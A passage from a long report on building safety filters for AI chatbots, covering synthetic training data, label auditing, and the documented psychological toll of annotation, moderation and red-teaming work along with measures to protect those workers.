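Filters that read replies are harder to train on examples with the working details removed. Without those details, a harmful reply may contain only the "very basic or vague information about chemical weapons" that Anthropic's published rules classify as harmless. Labelling it harmful would teach the filter to block encyclopaedia articles.

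Some evidence suggests that a filter can recognise a harmful reply before it reaches the details. Sharma and colleagues examined about 10,000 replies to attacks. When the reply filter had caught one, they cut it off at the point where the filter would have stopped Claude. A model that judged these shortened replies found harmful information in only 117 of them, so the openings must have contained strong clues. But the filter had learned from complete replies, so this doesn't prove that one trained only on openings would do as well.

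Reusing old data is another way to avoid writing new hazardous text. *constitutional-bioguard-response*, by the developer jang1563, describes a small filter for replies about biology that was trained entirely on existing datasets. It caught 92% of 343 harmful replies but also flagged 19% of 211 harmless ones, and a somewhat larger open filter did better on both measures. It also flagged harmful replies on other subjects almost as often as those on biology. Training on the old data had produced a filter that recognised harm in general, which wouldn't be enough for a filter with a narrow rule about weapons.

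A team that isn't sure whether its filter needs training examples with working details can train one on replies without them, then have an authorised specialist test it on a few dozen complete replies in a secure location. If the filter catches these replies, the team has no reason to generate thousands more. If it misses them, the team at least knows which details it needs.

### Text unlike real misuse

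Models tend to write harmful requests that are too obvious. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used collections of harmful requests for testing models, rely heavily on explicitly malicious wording. Phrases such as "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught" appear often, though real criminals would seldom state their intentions so openly.

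The requests also repeat one another. AdvBench has 520, generated with an open model that no longer refused harmful requests. Over 45% are nearly identical to at least one other request, and 11% are almost exact copies. At a looser standard of similarity, only about 11% of AdvBench is unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench has far fewer duplicates, at 16%, compared with 3.5% for its own maths sample. Part of the gap is probably due to format, since short commands resemble each other more than maths problems with different stories do. Even so, a model that refuses one of these requests has effectively passed the test on its near-copies too, so the final score makes it look safer than it is.

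A filter trained on such text again relies on telltale words, so it catches only people who say they are criminals. HaloGuard's developers tried to prevent this by giving the generator real prompts to imitate, including short and badly written ones. They also noticed that models write longer messages than requested, so they asked for shorter ones.

These measures probably help, but real messages are still the only sure test. OpenAI's moderation filter, for instance, got better at detecting self-harm mostly because of users' messages, not synthetic ones. The false alarms over Middle East news happened because the synthetic prompts hadn't included that kind of conversation. The partners should therefore train on generated text where they must and keep it out of the main test set.

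### Auditing the generated data

Suppose the partners had a model generate all 30,000 messages. Someone still needs to find out how many have the wrong label, but they don't have to read everything. A random sample gives a good estimate, and the necessary size depends on three numbers: the error rate the partners expect (*p*), the margin they can accept (*d*), and how confident they want to be. For 95% confidence the formula is

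*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

If they expect about 10% of the labels to be wrong and want an estimate within 2 percentage points, they need 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.0004, or about 865 messages. Correcting for the size of the dataset lowers this only slightly, to 841. At 200 short messages an hour, reading 865 would take a little over four hours. With HaloGuard's proportions, the reader would see about 300 harmful messages instead of 10,500.

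If the reader finds 87 wrong labels, the error rate is probably between 8% and 12%, or 2,400 to 3,600 wrong labels in the whole dataset. This 2-point margin applies only to the dataset as a whole. If the sample divides evenly among hate speech, self-harm and weapons, each topic has about 288 messages and a margin of 3.5 points. To get within 2 points on every topic, the partners would have to read about 865 messages for each, or nearly 2,600 in all.

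The reader should label each message before seeing its existing label, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. Even then, a disagreement doesn't always mean the generator made a mistake. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their filter disagreed with public benchmarks, and blamed the benchmark for 51.5% of them. Some of the benchmark labels were clearly wrong, such as one that marked "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. But the developers judged every case by their own rules, so some of the supposed mistakes may only be differences of policy. The partners should have a second person settle the disagreements.

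Wrong labels often come in groups, because one badly written rule can produce hundreds of them. Correcting only the 87 messages would leave the rest of the errors in place. The partners should find the rules that caused the errors, rewrite them, regenerate the messages that were based on them, and audit a fresh sample.

An audit of this size can't rule out rare but serious problems. If the reader finds no working weapons instructions among the 865 messages, the true rate could still be as high as 0.35% (roughly 3 ÷ 865), or about 100 of the full 30,000 messages. For the weapons messages, the partners need an automatic search of the whole set for signs of technical detail, such as quantities, temperatures and numbered steps. Only the weapons specialists should open the messages it flags.

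## What the work does to annotators and red-teamers

Even if a model writes most of the 30,000 messages, people will have to read hundreds of them, and a few people will write hate speech or play an abuser to test the filter. Very few researchers have measured how this work affects people. The best evidence comes from studies of content moderators, who decide whether posts may stay on a website and often work with images and video as well as text.

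People who are repeatedly exposed to other people's suffering can develop secondary traumatic stress, which resembles post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and includes unwanted memories and constant alertness. The closely related term vicarious trauma also covers changes in how people see themselves and the world, such as coming to believe that most people can't be trusted. Under the main American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, repeated exposure through a screen has counted toward a PTSD diagnosis since 2013, but only if it is part of the person's job.

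### What clinical interviews found

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, went further than earlier researchers by interviewing moderators as well as giving them questionnaires. The larger group, 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, only filled in questionnaires. They spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material, and about two-thirds had dealt with content involving child abuse.

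The smaller group was 45 people in the Seattle area. Trained interviewers assessed each of them for psychiatric disorders twice, three months apart. Nineteen were moderators. The other 26 were data labellers and technical support workers who had similar pay, hours and education to the moderators but didn't expect to see anything distressing at work.

| Result at the start of the study | Moderators abroad (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison group (26) |
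|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | No interviews | 1 person | Nobody |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Past major depression, by interview | No interviews | 57.9% | 26.9% |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms, such as headaches | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

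About a quarter of the moderators in each group had probable PTSD according to the questionnaire, roughly three times the highest rate that Gauthier and colleagues cite for the general population. Five of the 19 American moderators scored above the questionnaire's cutoff, but the interviewers found current PTSD in only one. Most studies of moderators use only questionnaires, so their rates probably overstate how many people have a disorder.

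The interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms 1.5 standard deviations higher than the comparison group's. Researchers usually call any effect above 0.8 large, but the average moderator scored only about 5 out of 80. The comparison group averaged 0.04, which means one person scored 1 and the other 25 scored 0. The interviewers rated symptoms only for people with a qualifying trauma. They counted moderation work as a qualifying trauma for all 19 moderators but found only one person in the comparison group who had one, so nearly everyone in that group seems to have scored zero automatically.

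The finding that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder is based on three cases among moderators and none in the comparison group. The difference in past depression involves more people (11 of 19 moderators against 7 of 26 in the comparison group), but some of those episodes may have come before the job. On the questionnaires, the two American groups did not differ significantly in PTSD or depression.

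Three months later, interviewers still found more PTSD symptoms in the moderators, who also reported more unwanted memories of their work. The differences in depression and physical symptoms were no longer significant, but this is weak evidence that the moderators recovered, because a study with 19 moderators could easily have missed a real difference.

The comparison group matters for a filter project because it included professional data labellers. Their results suggest that labelling itself did not cause the moderators' PTSD symptoms, but don't show how labelling hate speech all day would affect them.

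### Exposure, workplaces and coping

Gauthier and colleagues found no link between how many hours moderators spent on distressing material and how severe their symptoms were. Moderators had more severe symptoms if they were under more stress or coped by avoidance, for instance through denial or drinking. Those who thought worse of their workplace's attitude to wellbeing were more depressed but did not have significantly more PTSD symptoms.

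The strongest predictor of depression was how often people had negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser". This is less informative than it seems, because such thoughts are close to being a symptom of depression, so questionnaires about the two partly measure the same thing. The thoughts also predicted how depressed people would be three months later, but the analysis doesn't appear to have controlled for how depressed they already were.

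Two surveys from Middlesex University did find a link with exposure. In the earlier one, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, Ruth Spence and colleagues recruited moderators through social media and professional networks. Of the 188 who completed a measure of psychological distress, 34.6% were in the moderate-to-severe range and 6.9% were in the healthy range. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) wrongly reports that 93.1% had moderate to severe distress. That figure covers everyone outside the healthy range, including people with low or mild distress.

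In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) repeated the survey at a single company. Of its roughly 200 moderators, 160 responded, so the sample was much less likely to be skewed towards unhappy people. Moderate-to-severe distress affected 24.4%, down from 34.6% in the open survey, and another 24.4% were in the healthy range. The drop could mean that the open survey attracted people in distress, but the company's moderators were also younger, more often male and mostly in Asia.

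In both surveys, moderators who encountered distressing material every day had more distress and secondary trauma than those who encountered it less than once a month. This doesn't really contradict the finding about hours, because the surveys compared daily exposure with almost none, while the study by Gauthier and colleagues mainly compared moderate exposure with slightly more. Most people in that study spent about four hours a day or less on such material.

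In the earlier survey, the link with exposure disappeared once Spence and colleagues accounted for whether moderators had supportive colleagues, got feedback about the value of their work, and felt bad about taking breaks. Spence and colleagues conclude that a good workplace protects people. It may, but distress can also make people withdraw from colleagues and feel guilty about breaks, and a survey that asks everything at once can't show which came first.

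The questionnaires may work less well in some countries. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) examined 143 papers that tested psychological measures in related jobs and found serious gaps in the regions where much of this work takes place. A cutoff score that identifies depression reasonably well in Seattle may be less accurate for someone in Manila answering in English.

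### Reading harmful text

Direct evidence about text annotators is thin. Al Emadi and Zaghouani (2024) conclude in *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies* that prolonged exposure to hate speech harms annotators and researchers mentally and physically. They reviewed existing research, much of it about social media moderators, and collected no data from annotators because they had no ethics approval for interviews or surveys. They argue that annotators have a harder job than moderators because they must read every item closely to choose a label, which is plausible but untested.

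The most useful figures come from *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), a DeepMind paper for which people rated how toxic texts were. Every few hours, the researchers asked the annotators how the task affected their wellbeing compared with similar work without toxic language. Based on each person's most negative answer, 30.2% said it affected them "much more" and 32.1% "a bit more", while 26.4% saw no difference and 11.3% said it affected them less. These percentages are consistent with a group of just 53 people. Using the most negative answer also counts someone who had one bad afternoon the same as someone who was upset for weeks.

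*HateBuffer* (Park et al., 2025) measured people's mood and fatigue before and after they moderated hateful comments. Everyone finished in a worse mood and more tired, including the groups who saw a softened version of the text. But no group moderated harmless comments, so some of the fatigue may have come from the repetitive task.

Annotators differ in how much hateful text affects them. In interviews for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of crowdworkers who labelled misogynistic tweets, one participant said that with most tasks they would keep going, but that hate speech made them leave the computer about every half hour. Another said one tweet didn't really irritate them, although they still labelled it hate speech.

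Besides causing distress, the work may make annotators less sensitive to hurtful text. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms* describes an experiment in which people lay in a brain scanner and read either hateful comments about Arab and Muslim immigrants or comments on subjects such as economics and politics. The second set was often rude too, which makes the comparison fairer. The researchers found that reading hate speech weakened brain responses involved in understanding other people's pain. The experiment was short, and a change in brain activity doesn't show that anyone became less kind. But if something similar happens over weeks of annotation, a person might feel fine while becoming less able to recognise what is hurtful, which would make their labels less accurate.

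The PTSD rates among image and video moderators probably don't apply to most text annotation. Many of the moderators had watched terrorism or child abuse, whereas a typical hate-speech dataset contains insults and stereotypes. People also seem to be more affected when they are closer to the event. *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* cites a study in which forensic scientists who worked in the field had more secondary traumatic stress than those in laboratories, although both groups had moderate levels.

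Some text could affect a reader much as a picture does. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, moderators who tended to think in mental images had somewhat more severe PTSD symptoms. A detailed account of a suicide might stay with them longer than a long list of slurs. The findings about workplaces seem more likely to carry over to work with text, since an unsupportive manager is unpleasant regardless of the material.

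### Writing harmful text

A red-teamer testing whether a chatbot will help a stalker has to write as a stalker until the chatbot helps or the red-teamer runs out of ideas. Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labor". They argue that it carries a risk ordinary moderation does not, because red-teamers help create the harmful text they read.

A possible danger of this work is moral injury, the guilt and shame people can feel after doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Someone with PTSD from an attack may fear another one, while someone with a moral injury may wonder what kind of person could have done what they did. A red-teamer who is very good at writing racist abuse might find that skill disturbing, even though the job required it.

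Pendse and colleagues support the argument with research on veterans and slaughterhouse workers. American veterans who had killed someone in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. Slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of depression and anxiety. Both kinds of work involve real deaths, which makes them very different from typing at a chatbot.

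A virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is closer to red-teaming. Participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman when she made mistakes in a memory test. They knew she wasn't real, but their bodies still showed signs of stress. When she communicated only through text, the stress was weaker but still measurable. This suggests that knowing the victim is imaginary doesn't fully protect people. The experiment doesn't show that the stress lasts beyond the session, and red-teamers have a better reason for what they do than Milgram's participants had.

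Pendse and colleagues cite interviews in which red-teamers described guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and a newspaper article by two people who had done the work and wrote of its "deep emotional toll". Their paper presents an argument and a set of analogies, but no new measurements. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's survey, by contrast, mostly reported very little distress.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), another DeepMind paper, suggests that short sessions of writing attacks needn't be upsetting. In two pilots, of 20 and 100 people, participants tried to make a chatbot break rules about harmful language. Seven said the task had affected their wellbeing less than similar tasks without harmful language, and seven said the effect was about the same. The rest said they hadn't encountered any harmful language. The chatbot may rarely have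 produced any, or participants may not have counted what they wrote themselves. Either way, the pilots are poor evidence about red-teamers who get a chatbot to produce harmful language all day.

### Who does the red-teaming

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) is based on interviews with 17 people involved in red-teaming in China, including company staff, outside contractors and university researchers. Most worked mainly with text. Their employers generally offered no formal psychological support, so colleagues helped one another or kept quiet. One person said of the company, "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Another felt partly to blame for the harm the work did to colleagues.

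Some of the strain came from how red teams were staffed and managed, not from the content. They were usually smaller than the teams defending the product, and managers sometimes pressed them to go easy. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the defenders ought to win. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and in another the whole red team was four part-time interns. Testers in these positions can't easily refuse an unpleasant assignment.

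One of the two women interviewed said her company had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. Men who disliked the work had left or moved to other tasks, and managers regarded women as more "stable" and less likely to resign. This is one person's account of one company, and it concerns images rather than text. It does show how a lack of complaints can mislead, since a manager might conclude that the women didn't mind the work when they may only have had fewer chances to leave or change tasks.

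### Red-teamers from the targeted group

People who have experienced a prejudice are often the best at spotting it, so projects have good reason to recruit them. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested how this work affects them. They recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, a group many South Koreans look down on as less intelligent and less capable. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express this prejudice, and completed the same psychological scales before and after. Together, the participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

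| What the scales measured | Change after the session | Size, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Expectation of being stereotyped | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | – |

Participants came away thinking worse of their group's standing but not, on average, of themselves. Several took the chatbot's insults as evidence of what other people secretly believe, because it had learned from so much human writing. That would make the insults harder to dismiss than those of a single human bigot. One participant said it felt as if "the whole world is speaking to me".

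Participants had mixed feelings whether their attacks succeeded or failed. Some were proud of a successful attack but hurt by the output. When the chatbot refused, some were disappointed but also comforted that it had defended them. One participant whose attacks all failed was ashamed of repeatedly trying to make the chatbot call people from regional universities inferior. Participants who put in more effort tended to lose more self-esteem.

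Five of the 20 had reactions such as a pounding heart or a feeling that their future would turn out badly, which led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 said the session was too short, and most were willing to do it again. In interviews, people said they had enjoyed using painful experience as expertise, had become more critical of AI, and felt they were protecting others like them.

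The harms appear in the scales, while the evidence for benefits comes only from interviews. The benefits may still be real, since the scales didn't measure purpose or skill. But participants may have wanted to please the researchers, who had just paid them and explained why the work mattered. Kim and colleagues had no comparison group. They also did no later follow-up, so the distress might have faded by the evening or lasted for weeks. The fall in regard for the group only just reached statistical significance. On the other hand, Kim and colleagues screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so reactions might be worse in a project without such screening.

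### OpenAI's contractor in Kenya

The best-known case of harm from labelling text for a safety filter became public in January 2023, when Billy Perrigo reported on it in *TIME*. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an American outsourcing company with staff in Nairobi. Some of the passages described child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide in detail. About three dozen workers labelled them so that OpenAI could train a detector of toxic text.

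According to *TIME*, OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. All four workers interviewed by *TIME* said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of sexual abuse. They said they were expected to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama offered sessions with counsellors, but the workers said these were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to be productive.

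Sama disputed much of this. It told *TIME* that it asked workers for 70 passages a shift, that they could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that they could see licensed therapists individually as well as in groups. OpenAI said it took the mental health of its contractors' workers seriously, had set no productivity targets, and had left Sama responsible for pay and mental health support. It also said it had understood that workers could decline the material without penalty.

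Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. It had begun a separate pilot for OpenAI that involved collecting sexual and violent images, some of them illegal in the United States. OpenAI said it had never wanted the illegal images and blamed a miscommunication. When the work ended, some workers moved to projects that paid less and others lost their jobs.

In July 2023 former workers on the project asked Kenya's parliament to investigate the outsourcing of such work. One of them, Mophat Okinyi, told *The Guardian* that he had read up to 700 passages a day and that the work had damaged his family life. His figure is nearly three times the highest one the workers gave *TIME* and ten times Sama's, and nobody has published records that would show which figure is correct.

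People often connect this case with a larger one. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya had been diagnosed with severe PTSD. They had reviewed posts, images and videos for Sama, and the diagnoses formed part of their lawsuit against Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. A Kenyan appeal court had ruled that September that the country's courts could hear claims against Meta. The diagnoses are much stronger evidence than interviews with journalists, but they concern different material, and the people assessed were claimants rather than a random sample of moderators, so they can't be used to estimate how many of OpenAI's annotators became ill.

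The OpenAI project is still the closest real parallel to the partners' own. It shows that text alone can leave some people saying a year later that it damaged them. It can't show how common this is, or how much of the damage came from the passages rather than the quotas and pay.

### Does the work cause the harm?

Several things other than the text could explain annotators' poor mental health. One is that people who already had problems were more likely to take the job. Gauthier and colleagues didn't assess anyone before they started moderating, and say their results don't prove that the work causes illness. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed 311 moderators from early in their employment for up to 18 months, which is a better design. But staff of the outsourcing company TaskUs ran the study, and all the moderators were offered resilience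 training, so it can't show what the job does to people without that training.

Self-selection can also bias the results, though nobody knows in which direction overall. Distressed people may be more willing to answer a survey about mental health, which would raise the reported rates, but the worst affected may have resigned before the survey arrived, which would lower them.

Low pay and insecure work, rather than the harmful text, may well be causing annotators' mental health problems. OSHwiki, the online encyclopaedia of the European Union's workplace safety agency, describes data workers who face impossible targets, wage deductions and constant surveillance. al-Hammada (2024), in *If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks*, reports on Syrian refugees in Lebanon who never know when the next project will come and can't open a bank account. These circumstances would weigh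 on their mental health even if the material they labelled were harmless.

Comparing the American moderators with those abroad gives a rough test of whether low pay is the main cause. If it were, the Americans should have been much healthier, since more than half of them earned at least $90,000 a year, while nearly four-fifths of the moderators abroad earned $30,000 or less. Yet about 26% of each group had probable PTSD. This is weak evidence that decent pay would not solve the problem by itself. The American figure is five people out of 19, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 51%, and the groups also differed in cost of living and much else.

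In many cases the causes of harm can't be separated. Noema's *The Human Cost Of Our AI-Driven Future* describes Abrha, who fled the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, then had to watch footage of the same war every day as a moderator for Sama. He lost the job, couldn't find another in Nairobi and eventually went home. The war, the moderation work and unemployment could each have harmed him, and together they were probably worse than any one alone.

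A fair assessment would also consider what people would otherwise be doing. Of the 160 moderators Spence and DeMarco surveyed, 89 had previously worked in customer support at the same company, and half of those said that moving to moderation had improved their wellbeing. Dealing with angry customers can be worse than moderating offensive posts. This result relies on people's memories and excludes anyone who had already left, but a poor score doesn't always mean the job made someone worse off.

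The evidence is stronger for a short-term effect than for lasting illness. Park et al. and Kim and colleagues measured the same people before and after a session, so differences in who takes such jobs can't explain the change. Reading or writing hateful text probably upsets many people for a while. Whether text alone causes lasting disorders, and in how many people, is unknown, but the workers' accounts from Kenya make such disorders likely enough that a project should plan for them.

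The partners' work would involve little exposure by moderators' standards. With a strict screen, finding 3,000 harmful messages takes about 38 hours of reading. An average moderator abroad would spend that long on distressing material in 13 working days. If several annotators share the reading, it is unlikely to make most of them ill. The people most at risk are those who write or check messages encouraging suicide, those who read hatred aimed at their own group, and anyone whose past makes a particular message especially distressing. The partners can't always identify these people in advance.

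The researchers could also help fill the gap in the evidence with little effort, by asking annotators to complete a short distress scale before the first batch, after the last and again three months later. This would make the annotators human subjects, so the ethics board would have to approve it. Results from a dozen annotators would prove little on their own, but if other filter projects used the same scale, researchers could pool the results to get a baseline for people who work with text.

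## Protecting annotators and red-teamers

Kirk and colleagues give research teams five instructions for looking after people who handle harmful text: brief them, check in with them, limit what they read, support them, and debrief them at the end. The advice comes mostly from experience. Researchers have tested only a few protective measures, usually with images, and the most relevant experiment with text was disappointing. For most of the other measures, research teams have to weigh known drawbacks against a benefit that nobody has measured.

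### Telling people what they will read

Before applicants accept the job, a briefing tells them what kind of text they will read, how much of it there is and how bad it gets. It is easy to brief ten hired annotators in a meeting, but crowdworkers choose tasks on a website, where a short description is often the only briefing they get.

For *Locating Risk*, Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design tasks that can expose workers to harmful text, most of them in American companies. Many told workers little about the risks. Some feared that a warning would drive workers away and delay the project. Others worried about priming, since workers who expect bias may find more of it. One recommended describing a task vaguely, as collecting opinions about a computer system. Another assumed that crowdworkers had already seen everything on the internet. The designers had no shared standard to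 follow, and one said that nobody at their company would face consequences for failing to warn workers.

Priming is a reasonable concern in a study of spontaneous reactions, but it matters much less for a filter project, where every annotator has to read a definition of hate speech before starting. The fear of losing workers is harder to assess because the interviews didn't measure how many people a warning puts off. But someone who leaves after reading an accurate warning is the person it was meant to help. Leaving out a warning may also make the data worse. One designer had the impression that workers who hadn't had a proper warning gave shorter, vaguer answers, but didn't measure this.

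In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held separate design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three employees of crowdwork platforms to find out what a good warning contains. Many of the workers wanted to know specifically what they would see. The phrase "sensitive content" was too vague, and even the designers disagreed about what it meant. One thought it referred to workers' private information. A platform executive suggested giving the odds of seeing a particular kind of material, such as 1 in 100.

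The partners can give applicants fairly accurate odds of seeing each kind of message because they choose the mix. If they copy HaloGuard's proportions, they could state in their notice that about a third of the messages are harmful, that some encourage suicide, and that others are pleas for help from people in distress. They could also link to a few real examples that applicants can choose whether to open.

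Studies of social media users suggest that warnings can make some people more anxious beforehand, so the purpose of a warning should be to let people choose whether to read the text, not to make it easier to read. Even with a good warning, people don't always know what will upset them. One crowdworker realised that they never wanted to see people getting injured only after a task had shown them a violent fight. The partners could give each recruit a short paid trial, then ask again whether they want the job. This would catch some of these cases for about an hour's pay per recruit.

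### Stopping without losing pay

One crowdworker found part of a task so stressful that they wanted to skip it, but felt they had to finish. Payment rules often create this pressure. A designer in the interview study told workers that they could leave at any time without negative effects, yet anyone who left early got no money. Someone 40 minutes into an hour-long task would have to endure another 20 minutes or lose the pay they had already earned.

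Several workers suggested partial payment for people who stop before finishing a task, and some designers agreed. One designer pointed out that they would still want to use the data from unfinished tasks. Paying by the hour is simpler and removes most of the problem. Annotators also need to be able to skip a single message without giving a reason, while still being paid for their time. If managers track how often each person skips, people will stop skipping, so the partners should count skips by message rather than by annotator.

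The messages people skip are likely to be the worst ones, and somebody else still has to label them. If members of a targeted group skip more often than others, the labels will also underrepresent their judgement. The partners can discard a message that several people skip, unless the filter needs messages of that kind.

Extra pay for distressing work is more controversial. Crowdworkers in the design sessions suggested $30 to $50 an hour, while one reported earning about $12.50. Some designers worried that a premium would tempt people to ignore their own limits, and one proposed paying it without advertising it. The platform executive suggested letting workers choose between one harmful question and five extra harmless ones for the same money, but people who refuse the harmful question would then have to work longer. It would be fairer to pay one good hourly rate for every topic, so that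 an annotator who turns down the self-harm messages and labels something else loses no pay.

No trial has tested any of these payment schemes. Paying workers by the hour and letting them skip items without losing pay is still easy to justify, because at worst it wastes some wages, and without it workers have little real ability to withdraw consent after the first day.

### An exposure budget

In *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up*, Zaghouani (2026) draws on twenty years of making Arabic datasets and lists daily limits among the usual safeguards for annotators. He also recommends letting people opt out and spreading difficult material across a team. Projects seldom publish the limit they used, but Swain, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) do so in *STEMTOX*, a study of toxic internet memes. They gave each annotator at most 50 memes a day and held a daily 15-minute wellbeing session. They don't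 explain why they chose 50 and didn't compare it with any other number.

A daily cap on labelling also limits what annotators can earn. In the first round of Swain and colleagues' project, twelve student annotators shared 6,300 memes, with three labels for each meme. That is 1,575 labels per person, or at least 32 days of work at 50 a day. Each annotator received $40 for the round, about $1.25 a day. Swain and colleagues describe this as much more than the local minimum wage, which may be true by the hour, since 50 labels at 20 seconds each take only 17 minutes. But nobody could live on 17 minutes of paid work a day, so people who depend on the income may take a second job labelling similar material elsewhere.

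The partners can set their own limit by calculating an exposure budget. If three people label each of the 30,000 messages and each label takes 20 seconds, the work takes 500 hours (30,000 × 3 × 20 ÷ 3,600). Ten people working two hours a day would finish in 25 days. A model that screened out 60% of the messages as harmless would reduce the work to 200 hours, or ten days.

The shorter schedule isn't necessarily easier on annotators. With HaloGuard's proportions, 10,500 of the messages are harmful. If the screen removes only harmless messages, all 10,500 are among the 12,000 that remain, so the harmful share rises from about one in three to seven in eight. Each annotator then reads as many harmful messages as before in less than half as many days.

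| Plan for ten annotators | Total hours | Schedule | Harmful messages read per person | Per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything | 500 | 25 days of 2 hours | 3,150 | 126 |
| Screen out 60% and finish early | 200 | 10 days of 2 hours | 3,150 | 315 |
| Screen out 60% and work shorter days | 200 | 25 days of 48 minutes | 3,150 | 126 |
| People label only a test set of 3,000 messages | 50 | 5 days of 1 hour | 315 | 63 |

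These figures count weapons messages, which will upset few people, but omit pleas for help, which may upset many. They are also based on a perfect screen. With a real one, people would have to check a sample of what it removed.

A cap of 50 labels a day would extend the full job to 180 working days without changing how many harmful messages each person reads in total. Hiring more annotators would lower each person's share but expose more people. The option in the last row of the table is much better on both counts. Since a language model can now label most training data about as well as crowdworkers, the partners can have people label only the test set and spend a few more hours auditing the rest. If they still need people to label everything, they should use the time saved by screening to shorten the working day.

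No experiment shows that 126 harmful messages a day are safer than 315, or that two hours is a sensible maximum. The evidence about moderators doesn't show whether a small amount every day is better than a larger amount on fewer days. The partners should therefore treat the limit as provisional and lower it if people report trouble sleeping or start avoiding the work.

A model can also score the messages for severity before anyone reads them. The partners could then spread the worst ones evenly across batches, so that nobody reads forty suicide messages in a row, and send self-harm batches only to people who have agreed to them. A participant in the design sessions suggested reserving self-harm tasks for people with relevant professional experience. That would narrow the range of people whose judgements train the filter, and experience may only make someone used to the material.

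Engineers rarely need to read the messages. Kirk and colleagues suggest that engineers write and test their code with harmless dummy text and bring in the real data only when they train the model. This takes almost no extra work and means fewer people have access to the weapons messages.

### Blurring pictures and softening words

Another way to limit exposure is to alter what people see. In *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018) designed experiments with blurred images to find out how little of an image a moderator needs to see to classify it correctly. Park et al. summarise encouraging results from later studies. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) showed moderators greyscale and blurred images, and found that their emotional responses were more positive and their decisions no less accurate. Das and colleagues (2020) let moderators uncover parts of a blurred image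 when they needed to, which reduced distress further.

Even for images, blurring often hides the information a moderator needs, according to *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022), which also notes that the moderators in the greyscale and blurring experiment had trouble using the blurred pictures.

Obscuring harmful material to protect annotators works poorly for text. A gory photograph can shock someone before they have worked out what it shows, and removing colour or detail weakens that shock while leaving enough to classify. A hateful sentence hurts because of what it means, and annotators have to understand it to label it, so blurring it doesn't protect them if they can still read it.

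The closest equivalent for text is to hide or replace the worst words. Park et al. tested this by dividing 80 people into four equal groups and having everyone moderate the same 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the original comments. A second saw them with the target of the hatred covered up, and a third saw them with the offensive phrases softened by a language model. The last group saw both changes but could click to reveal the original words.

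Softening the text didn't measurably protect participants' mood. On a scale from −24 to 24, the groups' average mood began between 10 and 12 and ended between −0.3 and 2.7, with no significant difference between groups. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but both groups that read softened text finished in a slightly worse mood than the group that read the originals. Even so, 75% of the participants asked about softening agreed that it had protected their wellbeing.

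People who read only softened comments also took longer, averaging 26 minutes compared with 18 for those who read the originals. The extra time with the material may have cancelled out any benefit. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 80% in every group, but people who saw altered comments rated the hateful ones as less severe, at about 3.6 out of 5 instead of 3.9. If the partners collected severity ratings this way, their filter would underestimate how severe hateful comments are.

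The method has another weakness for a project creating new labels. The researchers knew which phrases to soften because their comments came from a dataset that people had already annotated. The partners would need a model to find the phrases, and it would probably miss veiled hatred, which has no obvious words to replace. Covering the target is worse, since the target may be the only difference between hate speech and a complaint about the local council. The partners should let annotators read the real text and mask it for people who don't have to judge it, such as a manager checking whether the labelling tool works.

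The effect of pleasant distractions seems to depend on the material too. Park et al. mention one study in which watching videos of landscapes and baby animals during breaks improved the mood of people annotating footage of car accidents. In another, cute and relaxing pictures did not help people who were moderating sexist, racist and threatening text. Breaks are still worth having for the rest, but there is little reason to fill them with cute pictures.

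### Getting out of character

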